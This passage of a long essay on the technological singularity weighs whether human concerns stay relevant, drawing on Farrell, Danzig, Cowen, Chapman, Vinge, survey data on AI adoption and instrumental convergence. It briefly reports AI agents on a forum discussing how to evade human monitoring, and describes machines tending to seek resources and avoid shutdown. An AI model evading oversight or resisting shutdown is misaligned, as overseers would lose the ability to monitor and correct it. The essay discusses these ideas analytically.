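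In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, the novelist Terry Bisson similarly wrote that the singularity had happened in his mother's lifetime. She grew up in a small Kentucky town, thirty miles from the nearest city, which her family visited once a year by overnight steamboat. She knew the singer Caruso only as a name in the newspaper until she heard him on a record. Later she flew to her son's wedding in New York in three hours, and two weeks before her death she received a telephone call from Thailand. One night near the end of her life, when her mind often wandered, she asked "What happened here?" as Bisson drove her past the neon signs on the new bypass.

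The old woman found her world unrecognizable, but people in it still used their astonishing machines to keep in touch with their families. Bisson's details also support this point, though he doesn't argue it. The call from Thailand was from his sister, one of the first calls his mother ever knew was from Uncle Jim, and the car phone rang on the bypass because his wife wanted him to remember the ice cream.

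Bisson was less perceptive about the future. Like Walton, he thought progress had levelled off, and the same evidence counts against him. He called the iPod just a refinement of the wind-up gramophone, and was sure that computers would never tell people anything the machines hadn't been told to say. He may be right about the iPod, but one great transformation in the past doesn't rule out another.

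### How a price or a form stands in for the world

In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell, who has developed Shalizi's idea with him, explains how a market or a bureaucracy could outdo a human mind, which neither Shalizi's post nor Bisson's editorial does. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single brain could hold all the knowledge a complex economy uses. The makers of car batteries don't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what it costs. If a mine floods, the price of lithium rises and battery makers on other continents use less of it, although most of them have never heard of the mine. Because the price leaves out nearly everything, including whether any miners drowned, millions of strangers can use it to coordinate.

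Bureaucracies do something similar with categories. Farrell cites the anthropologist James Scott, who argued that states replace detailed local knowledge with thin summaries that officials can read and use to tax and administer. Suppose a grandmother is bringing up her daughter's children, and the benefits form has boxes for "parent" and "legal guardian" but none for her. The official who refuses her claim may be kind, but he has four hundred forms to get through, and he can do that only because the form leaves out most of what her neighbours know about her. She may then go to court to become a legal guardian, changing her family to fit a form that was meant to describe it.

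In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call all such summaries coarse-grainings, or representations that keep a few features of something complicated and discard the rest. Macaques use them too. They exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough idea of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are coarse-grainings of enormous collections of human writing. Training turns words into numbers and keeps the statistical patterns among them. Because developers train a model to do well on average, it tends to do worse on unusual cases and may give no sign of it, so it could serve the grandmother as badly as the form does.

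In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that markets, bureaucracies and machines all reduce reality to narrow inputs (prices, forms and bits, respectively) and then look for patterns in them at a scale no person could manage. They get their information differently: "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge". A supermarket offers a discount in exchange for a record of what people buy, a tax office requires people to file returns, and an AI company collects what people have already put on the internet.

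Danzig calls markets, bureaucracies and AI intelligent, and Farrell says that none of them is. They disagree largely about the word, since Danzig applies it to anything that turns information into useful decisions by a process that is hard to see into. Both men want readers to find AI less exotic. Danzig observes that people once thought markets and bureaucracies artificial and alienating, but mostly got used to them. That may show that the early complaints were exaggerated, or that people get used to being treated badly.

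Farrell and Shalizi go further and call it "a category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In their view, someone who uses a chatbot is dealing indirectly with the many people whose writing went into it, much as someone who buys a shirt is dealing indirectly with its weavers. Gray reports that members of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, discussed evading human monitoring, considered forming a trade union and founded a religion, though some people suspected human interference. Their view could explain this, since people have written a great deal about unions and religions, and a system built from that writing could produce such talk without wanting anything. But if such a system evaded monitoring only because it was imitating a character in a story, people would still be unable to monitor it.

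### Language models as the turning point

Gregory Conti, who teaches political philosophy, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, a 2026 essay for *Compact*, he argues that generative AI has already changed humanity's place in the cosmos by undermining "our status as the distinctive bearers of language". Earlier inventions made particular material processes more efficient, but developers expect generative AI to surpass everyone in creative and intellectual work. He also points out that industrial society took decades to form, which gave people time to correct their mistakes. He compares this to a house, which can keep its identity through years of repairs and extensions but not if it burns down overnight and is replaced.

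Conti's claim about language is right, but it shows only that humans have lost their exclusiveness. Until recently, anyone who received a sensible answer to a new question could be sure that a person had composed it. An only child who gains a brother can still talk, and her parents still love her. The value claim requires showing that human lives mattered because nothing else could talk. Conti's further worry, that people need real achievements as well as comfort, doesn't depend on exclusiveness and is harder to answer.

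He makes a stronger case about advice. He writes that young people can't tell whether their training will be useful, and that their elders doubt their own experience still applies. This is a small-scale version of the prediction claim. It requires only that the world change significantly within a single career, which may already be happening for some translators and programmers.

The heads of AI companies have also announced that the event is under way. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Both he and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, have used the image of an event horizon. Takeoff is a less final metaphor, because a pilot can still brake until the aircraft reaches a certain speed. The important question is whether AI has reached the equivalent point. Both men have a commercial interest in their claims. Conti relies heavily on what industry leaders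 say, and argues that anyone who calls AI a normal technology must think those leaders deluded about their own product. Perhaps they are, or perhaps they exaggerate to attract investors, so the case for a turning point has to rest on what the systems can do and how people's lives change.

### Whether AI removes the human check

Markets and bureaucracies are made of people, and people have repeatedly reformed them. Danzig notes that when these systems caused harm, governments sent in inspectors, auditors and judges. People inside a system can correct it too. Gray recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 averted a possible nuclear war when a faulty satellite system warned of an attack. Petrov used his own judgement even though he belonged to one of the most rigid organizations in the world. Whether a program in his place would have doubted the warning depends on how its designers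 had built it.

People inside an organization might refuse to serve it, but often nobody does. In 1964 Anders wrote an open letter to the son of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. According to *Technological Totalitarianism*, Anders argued that killing on an industrial scale had required a great many people who cooperated or chose not to know.

Danzig proposes supervising AI as a good office supervises junior officials, with training, tests, probation, audits, promotion and, if necessary, removal. This is sensible if the supervisors can keep up, but he concedes that the controls on markets and bureaucracies took centuries to develop and that AI will leave much less time to react. Farrell adds that a citizen can at least in principle follow the paper trail behind an official's decision, while the workings of a language model are extremely hard to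 trace. But he thinks AI might also be useful for summarizing huge public debates or helping people with little influence argue their case.

Gray is more pessimistic. Like Vinge, he expects a national ban only to hand the work to rivals, and he adds that humanity can't agree to stop because it doesn't exist as something that makes decisions. Yet individual governments reformed the factories while competing with one another for trade. Sending children to school instead of the mill only reduced a country's output, though, and a country that gives up a decisive weapon may lose a war. Gray's argument is therefore much stronger for military AI than for chatbots or AI in benefits offices.

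People also have influence over these systems because the systems depend on them. Butler's machines had reason to be kind because they couldn't reproduce without human help. States likewise need taxpayers and soldiers, and Conti argues that this is why they grant rights. A government that could fund itself from the revenue of AI companies and defend itself with robots would, like one funded by oil, have little need to please its people. "If citizens no longer have economic or military value, they will become subjects", he writes. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of influence like this, without a revolt by the machines.

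Butler's comparison with horses supports this fear more than it supports his reassurance, because the number of working horses collapsed once engines could do their work. Unlike horses, people already have the vote. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians work hard to win their votes. But pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves, and it is uncertain how much influence pensioners would keep if nobody's work were needed.

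### What surviving the first overtaking proves

Farrell writes that once people understand what markets and bureaucracies already are, "you stop worrying about the Singularity". He has a point, since people have lived for generations among systems that nobody understands as a whole, and they have gone on falling in love and quarrelling over wills. Nobody supposes that a farmer's life counted for less in 1920 than in 1820 because a distant exchange now set the price of his wheat. If Shalizi is right that the Singularity happened between those dates, that is good evidence against the idea that human concerns become pointless whenever people live among vast systems they can't understand.

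The industrial precedent is much weaker evidence that people would keep their influence. People who came through one upheaval may not come through a larger one, and many did not survive the first. Shalizi dates its end to the close of a war in which industrial states used factories, railways and conscription offices to send millions of men to their deaths. The survivors kept some power to change these systems afterwards, largely because the systems could not run without them.

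The precedent is therefore reassuring only if AI also continues to need people. Farrell and Shalizi have reason to expect this, since they see a model as a condensation of human writing with no aims of its own. Conti expects the opposite, because the companies are trying to build AI that doesn't need human work. Danzig's most immediate concern applies either way, because it is about how existing markets and bureaucracies will use AI. The office that took a month to refuse the grandmother's claim could use AI to refuse it in a second, with no official who might be persuaded to make an exception.

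## The view that human concerns would keep their place

Danzig feared that AI would leave people too little time to react. Some writers who also expect AI to transform society think there will be more time, because institutions change only as fast as the people in them. Others think the speed hardly matters, because human concerns belong to the people who have them, and no machine can make a toothache or a daughter's wedding matter less to the person involved. These two arguments don't depend on each other.

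### Rebuilding every institution

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) said he expects people to have to rebuild all human institutions after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. He thinks this will leave them "drenched in meaning" for a long time, and exhausted by it. He made fun of the way people often imagine life after AGI, with nobody having anything to do except pick up a flute or go and pet a sheep.

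One of Cowen's examples is the policy institutes around Washington. He had seen one of them advertise for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with the help of AI agents. If one person can do that, the other institutes will have to work out what their staff are for. Cowen thinks people may do this rebuilding badly. In Buffalo, New York, he admires any building from before 1940 but dislikes everything built there after the war.

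He also expects the work to be slow. Americans took forty years to distribute electricity properly. Cowen thinks AI will spread faster, but he says that acquaintances at the AI company Anthropic who expect it to take a year or two are very wrong. In the meantime, AI makes people busier. An eighteen-year-old who ignores it until she is twenty-three will be five years behind her competitors, so hard work is unusually well rewarded now. More free time will come eventually, but Cowen, who is 64, doesn't expect to see it unless AI greatly lengthens his life.

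He seems to use "meaning" to refer to high stakes and urgent work. A family whose house has flooded has both but would prefer to have neither. The talk therefore better supports the claim that people will be busy than the claim that they will find their lives worthwhile. Still, people who are deciding how to rebuild their institutions matter to what happens.

Cowen admits that his own kind of work will lose value, because AI systems already know more than he does. He expects far fewer people to become intellectuals, though those who succeed may each be more important, as philosophers were in the nineteenth century when there were fewer of them. He has adapted by writing fewer books and making about two and a half times as many appearances in person as he did before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He expects other people to find work collecting data that AI systems lack, or as subjects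 in medical experiments. Being a medical subject is an odd way to stay relevant, because the experimenter needs the person's body and not their opinions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a more careful version of the argument about pace. They sort opinions by whether someone takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between what AI can do and what it changes. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, and expect a century of progress within a few years. People who want AI to fit into existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. The three researchers take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will mostly decide how soon society is transformed.

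Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years has to follow them for five years, however quickly the drug was designed. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they never meant that the effects of AI would be small.

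### What businesses report so far

In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The latest figure is 25.0% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Part of the increase comes from a change in the question. The Bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the figure from about 10% to about 18%. Under the new wording, use among companies with at least 250 employees still rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Because of an executive order, the Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", a term that includes ordinary customer service chatbots.

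Far more businesses use AI than report any effect from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Somebody was using AI in 69% of the firms, a much higher share than the Census Bureau finds, partly because surveys differ in whom they ask and how. But 89% of the executives said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about the number of jobs. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, which may be part of the explanation.

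The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between employees and their employers in its survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and about 6% reported a large effect. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. But the gap is also what Kapoor and his colleagues would predict, because a clerk who drafts a letter in half the time doesn't speed up an office where the letter then waits a week for a signature.

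AI's effects on the American economy as a whole are also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Nearly all of that comes from spending prompted by AI, and he calls the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, suggests that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

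This is good evidence that AI can improve enormously for three years without doing much to output or employment, but weaker evidence about the next three years. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had answered by January 2026 about the previous three years, which began when the models were far less capable. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years. Businesses' forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. American firms are adopting AI faster than they predicted six months ago, while the share of McKinsey's respondents who expected job losses last year was about twice the share who now report them.

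Job losses may also come late and all at once. Economists at Goldman Sachs count 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count excludes jobs that were never advertised. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers*, the economists think AI could eventually displace one worker in eleven and that companies have tended to save such layoffs for recessions. These figures are not evidence for or against the value claim.

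### Whether slowness only postpones the problem

By the end of the forty years that Cowen mentions, electricity was almost everywhere. If only slow adoption protects human concerns, they will still become irrelevant, but later. Cowen concedes much of this, since he doesn't see how anyone could keep a more productive technology out of the market in the long run. Kapoor and his colleagues go further and want people to remove some of the obstacles. They call identifying a bottleneck only the "starting point" and then ask how drug testing could become faster.

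Old organizations may not need to change, because new ones can replace them. A one-person think tank, for example, has no staff to retrain. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more than older ones. This is what one would expect early in such a replacement, though young firms have probably always been quicker to try new things.

One reply, in line with Vinge's view of a soft takeoff, is that a delay is valuable even if it is temporary. While electricity spread, people decided who would own the power lines, how far into the countryside they would run and what made a plug safe, and later generations lived with those decisions. Kapoor and his colleagues want people to use the time to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm from AI. This answers the influence claim for the transition but leaves open what happens afterwards, which matters less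 to Cowen at 64 than to the eighteen-year-old.

A better reply is that some work is slow because people want a person to do it. Cowen expects people to keep arguing about what makes a government legitimate, even if AI could do it better, because they won't be willing to hand the argument over. He also imagines Peruvians who want to adopt AI without giving up their way of life, and who want a person to come and listen to them first. Better machines wouldn't remove this kind of delay. Employers may feel something similar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, mentions sceptics who think bosses keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output.

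Competition would still weaken such preferences wherever people care mainly about the result. A patient may insist on a human surgeon if the robot is only slightly better, but probably not if twice as many patients die under the human. People can insist on a human only while they have the power to refuse the alternative, so this reply holds only if humans have not lost control.

### Concerns that don't depend on being needed

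In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026), who writes about meaning and nihilism, sees much less wrong with a life of flutes and sheep. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts a disaster, and Chapman uses the word for a future in which superintelligent AI solves humanity's problems. He says he has no idea whether that will happen. He accepts Vinge's point that nobody can imagine what a superintelligence might do, but he thinks people can still imagine what they themselves might do, because "if we survive, and remain human", we "won't be all that different".

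Chapman accepts that we can't predict what the world will be like after a singularity, but rejects the same claim about the people in it. Similarly, a woman who emigrates to a country where she can't read the street signs doesn't know what the town council will decide next week, but she knows that she will be hungry by evening and will miss her sister.

Chapman then argues that people are wrong about what makes their lives meaningful. Some worry that if AI satisfied every desire, nobody would have anything to look forward to. Chapman calls hope "a dysfunctional ploy", because it leads people to discount the present for the sake of what may happen someday. He thinks meaning exists only in the here and now, which will still exist after a singularity. Others worry about losing their work, but he believes only a minority find work meaningful. Many of the rest enjoy the companionship rather than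 the tasks, and they could still have that in something like a greatly improved village. Some meanings would fade, as some always have, and new ones would replace them.

Chapman is too critical of hope. A man who plants a walnut tree for his grandchildren isn't avoiding the present, and he may enjoy digging the hole because he imagines them climbing the tree. But a superintelligence that left the tree and the grandchildren alone wouldn't take that future from him. It could take away the hope of being the person who cures a disease or proves a famous theorem, which would be a real loss to the minority of people who have it.

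His argument also assumes a great deal. He says that people must survive and remain human, and his choice of a eucatastrophe means that they must also live in decent conditions. He doesn't claim that any of this is likely. Vinge's argument about endless growth is a reason to doubt that people would remain human even if everything went well.

Of these assumptions, Chapman's argument depends most on people remaining human, because his confidence about what they would care about rests on their staying much as they are. People would still have concerns in bad conditions, just as a prisoner in a freezing cell cares very much about a blanket. Extinction would end human concerns, but it would be a calamity partly because they had mattered until then. For people who do stay much the same, Chapman has a good answer to the idea that life after a singularity would be pointless even if it went well,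 but he offers no assurance that it will go well.

Borretti (2026), in *We Won’t “Just Hang Out”*, doubts that people would enjoy even the good outcome. To spend time with people, you have to be able to meet them, they have to want your company, and you have to want theirs. He thinks AI undermines all three conditions. As a teenager he made friends by asking strangers online for help installing the Linux operating system, but today he would ask an AI and meet nobody. He also expects AI entertainment to compete with friends for people's evenings, and he agrees with Conti that people who had never struggled for anything would be dull company.

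Borretti is right that people often make friends through needing help, and Chapman's village would have to replace that. But small children make friends in a sandpit without needing one another for anything. And if Borretti's prediction came true, people would be lonely, which is a pressing human concern.

Some people have already lived without having to work. *Blahtopias* (Brennan, 2026) quotes an essay by Clara Collier on the duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV at Versailles. Saint-Simon spent most of his life in disputes over matters such as who was entitled to a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. He is only one example, and Voltaire, who was also a courtier, had less petty concerns. But Saint-Simon's concerns were as intense as anybody's, which supports Chapman's view that concerns would persist. Their pettiness also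 supports Brennan's fear of a future that isn't terrible but is "just kind of blah".

Saint-Simon also had a more serious grievance, which was partly why he despised the king. The king had handed the government over to talented commoners, and the comforts of Versailles did not reconcile Saint-Simon to it. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, thinks people fear AI for a similar reason. They expect to lose agency and purpose, and she argues that medical progress won't make up for that. Chapman can reply that most people never got their purpose from being needed at work, but this doesn't address the loss of agency. Many people want a say in what happens to them. They would still want it if they lost it, and Chapman's argument gives no reason to think they would get it back.

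## Whether anything can be foreseen beyond superintelligence

Chapman accepted that nobody can imagine what a superintelligence might do. In 1998, a number of people who expected superintelligence told Vinge they rejected this view. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and in September they spent two weeks debating on a mailing list open to anyone. Eight of the commentaries later became a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

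### The 1998 exchange

In Vinge's experience, audiences usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level mind. These commentators more often objected to his claim that minds beyond that level would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, that superintelligence and very fast progress could both arrive without making the world unpredictable. Yampolskiy (2019) quotes his forecasts in *Unpredictability of AI*. A superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics. And because a superintelligence could remake the world to suit its values, anyone who knew its builders' values could predict roughly where the world would end up.

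This last forecast assumes that builders can give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, but he treated that as the exception. If Yudkowsky is right that human values are hard to pass on, we can predict little about a machine from what we know of its builders. Bostrom also admitted that someone who knew the machine's values might still be unable to picture the result. For example, someone who knew that a machine's goal was to maximize pleasure in the universe couldn't say what that universe would look like.

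The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that "unknowable" could only mean "unpredictable", and that predicting something only requires giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but he was clearly more likely to win. By this standard, people can make predictions about a world run by machines, but those predictions may be too weak to be useful. Knowing only that a roulette ball won't land on fourteen also meets the standard, and it would barely help a gambler.

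Hanson disputed Vinge's suggestion that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Goldfish don't understand us, he replied, because they apparently can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can and already have general ideas about many kinds of mind. During the open discussion, the programmer Hal Finney added that even insects get some things right about humans. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is, but it flies away from large animals and so can escape people with nets. Finney's example is less comforting than he made it sound, because a butterfly has no defence against insecticide.

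Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but for the debate he fell back on the milder claim that their progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had also begun to take seriously a tamer kind of superhuman, whose conscious part would be no deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition. People might follow such a creature's decisions without seeing where they came from, as a patient can follow an experienced doctor's advice. He wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

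Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and questioned the timing instead. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years are very hard to imagine. Vinge expected the future to become that hard to imagine within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought Vinge had given too little reason to expect it so soon.

### Predicting the result without the moves

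Neither man explained exactly how someone could foresee anything about a mind better than their own. Yudkowsky, who at seventeen had called life after the singularity futile to discuss, later offered an explanation in *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would predict the same arrival if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn might be different.

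*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, describes how an observer becomes less sure of a mind's exact actions, and more sure of their outcome, as that mind becomes more capable than the observer's own. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. A weaker player therefore cannot always predict Deep Blue's moves.

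Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so this is impossible. The proof rules out predicting every decision, but Yampolskiy agrees that people can still do better than chance. A beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. A superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against someone who plays perfectly, which any bright ten-year-old can learn to do.

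Chess ratings give a measure of how sure the observer can be about the outcome. Under the Elo system, if a player's rating is D points above her opponent's, her expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Between equals, D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. If D is 800, the exponent is −2, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect to collect about one point, from a single win or a couple of draws. He knows this before the first game starts, although he can't say what she will play next.

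Arbital shows that his knowledge of the result doesn't come from his guesses about the moves. Suppose that at every turn he writes down how likely he thinks each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and a second machine then picks one at random, using his probabilities. His expectations about the next move are the same for both machines, but he expects to do much better against the random one because it will sometimes pick a move that he rightly thought terrible. If Deep Blue makes a move that he thought terrible, he should start to worry, since it has probably found something he missed. He expects different results because he knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win.

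Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". Knowing a player's skill doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know the player's goals. Suppose a woman plays chess against her grandson, who is rated 800 points below her, and an onlooker thinks she is equally likely to want to win or to want to cheer him up by losing. Her expected score is 0.99 if she wants to win and 0 if she wants to lose, because she can always resign. The onlooker's forecast is the average, 0.495, slightly below the 0.5 expected when two equally good players both try to win. The forecast would never rise above 0.5, however much stronger she became.

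One reader objected beneath Yudkowsky's post that this was unremarkable. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader is right, but the prediction fails if somebody leaves the windows open in January and the heating can't keep the room at 20 degrees. This kind of prediction therefore works only if the system has a known goal and enough power to reach it. People could be fairly sure that a superintelligence had the power, but they might know very little about its goal.

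Forecasting is also easier in chess than elsewhere because a rating summarizes past games played under fixed rules. Nobody has a comparable record of past superintelligences. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, adds that an Elo rating gives the chances of winning but doesn't translate into anything beyond beating others. A machine's chess rating, for example, doesn't show how well, or for whose benefit, it would run a hospital.

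### What might hold whatever the goal

Some things may constrain a superintelligence even if nobody knows what it wants. The laws of physics are the most secure of these. A superintelligence presumably couldn't send a message faster than light, for instance. Nielsen pointed out that people can discover such limits without knowing what technology those limits will apply to. In 1982, for example, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

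Physics also limits what any mind can foresee. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* explains that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round disk on the table. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom has become more than two centimetres, about the size of a disk. No amount of intelligence would overcome this, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position more finely than the width of an atom. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes the argument that, for this sort of reason, extra intelligence is of limited benefit past a certain point.

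A superintelligence might not need to predict the ball's path, though, if it could move the ball where it wanted. People build embankments because they can't predict the course of a flooding river very well. The laws of physics permit both a world in which machines look after people and a world in which they don't, so we can infer almost nothing about human concerns from these limits, even though the limits are reliable.

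We might be able to predict more from scarcity and competition. Energy and matter within reach are finite, so if several superintelligences wanted them, the wasteful ones would lose ground to the efficient ones, whatever their goals. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used ordinary economics to estimate how growth might take off. At present, he argued, human impatience limits how much people invest. In a faster mode of growth, only the world's total wealth would limit investment, and past trends suggested a switch to that mode in about a century and a half.

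Hanson offered his mathematical predictions as evidence that people could know something about life after a singularity. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the mailing list, replied that the predictions rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. The argument from competition answers part of this objection, because it doesn't depend on what the competitors want. But it requires more than one competitor, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one superintelligence. Even a correct forecast of very fast growth wouldn't show whether people would own any of the proceeds.

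The third constraint, instrumental convergence, would apply even to a single superintelligence. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and a machine usually has to keep existing to achieve its goals. So machines with different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid destruction, and an observer can be more confident about their methods than about their goals. Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

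This is the most informative of the three because it concerns things that people need too. But it describes a tendency, and Yampolskiy overstates it by calling such intermediate goals universal. A machine built to solve one crossword and then switch itself off would have little use for a power station, and one that cared about keeping its promises might want more resources but still refuse to steal them. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that language models aren't developing into agents, the argument doesn't apply to them unless someone gives them goals to pursue.

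Bostrom's expanding sphere is instrumental convergence on the largest scale, and astronomers have seen no sign of one. Perhaps no other civilization nearby has built a superintelligence, or perhaps not all superintelligences expand. Vinge once suggested that alien civilizations might be too strange to notice, but in his replies he thought a better explanation was that intelligent species destroy themselves. The lack of any sign is only weak evidence for each of these explanations.

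### Two records of forecasting

All this concerns what people could foresee in principle. Their record in practice is easier to check, at least for the time before a singularity. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) set out what he expected by 1980. The paper appeared three years before Ulam recalled their conversation about a singularity.

He argued mainly that technology was running out of room. Faster machines had not made most large projects much quicker, he said, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. People had instead used the speed to do things on a larger scale in the same time, which had to stop once the scale reached the size of the Earth. He therefore expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He was right on the main point, since by 1980 the United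 States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other in an afternoon and neither could prevent it.

He was right about the direction of change in energy. He expected coal and oil to be available in greater quantities for two decades, and world oil production more than tripled by 1975, although the 1973 embargo made oil hard to buy even though it was plentiful. He thought that ten years of serious industrial effort would make nuclear reactors much more economical. By 1980 they supplied about a tenth of American electricity, but new ones were becoming very expensive to build.

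Von Neumann forecast pressures and limits but declined to forecast events. He wrote that it would be "presumptuous" to answer firmly whether there would be war before 1980, and that nobody could say how the crisis would end. His example is encouraging for anyone reasoning about superintelligence, but his method relied on human reaction times and habits staying much the same. These would no longer determine how fast events moved if machines made the decisions.

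In 1993, Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would likely arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and as of December 2026 his latest date is still four years away. He also expected automation "replacing higher and higher level jobs", and AI programs now do work in software and mathematics that once took years of training. He thought this would finally bring true technological unemployment, but business surveys show little sign of it so far. He was clearly right that people in 1993 vastly underestimated the internet. His claim that new ideas were spreading faster is harder to judge, and he admitted that this impression might just come from losing his imagination with age.

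Vinge made his best forecast in his 1998 replies, where he described a sign to watch for. If programmers went on engineering software step by step, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods for very powerful systems, a singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. In 2012, a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers now train their most powerful AI systems instead of writing out the rules. Vinge hedged by describing both possibilities, but he did say in advance which one would point towards a singularity.

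This is a respectable record for someone who thought no one could foresee what comes after superintelligence. But it can't show whether that view is right, because every forecast anyone can check so far is about the period before superintelligence.

### Whether all bets are off

If nothing about the world after a singularity can be foreseen, then we can't foresee that human concerns will be irrelevant in it. The influence claim, that human wishes will have no effect in that world, and the contribution claim, that nobody in it will want anything a human makes, are both predictions. Anyone who accepts the prediction claim in its complete form therefore has to give up both.

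The claim that human forecasts about the world after superintelligence are worthless rests on a forecast, that minds greater than ours will run that world and go on improving. Someone who makes the claim can consistently say that it is only about forecasters living now and doesn't predict what will happen to people. But to keep his reason for it, he has to allow that people can foresee a few large things about that world. He then needs a separate argument that human irrelevance is one of them.

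People probably can't foresee the particular inventions, institutions or events of a world run by superintelligence, but they can foresee some of what would happen if the machines had certain goals. They should be less confident about everything than they would be about an ordinary future. This weaker claim is close to the one Vinge fell back on in 1998. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between two kinds of forecast that the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished, "technological prediction" and "prophecy". In Popper's example, announcing that a typhoon is coming is prophecy, and explaining how to build a shelter that would withstand one is technological prediction. An engineer can be right about the shelter without knowing when the next typhoon is due.

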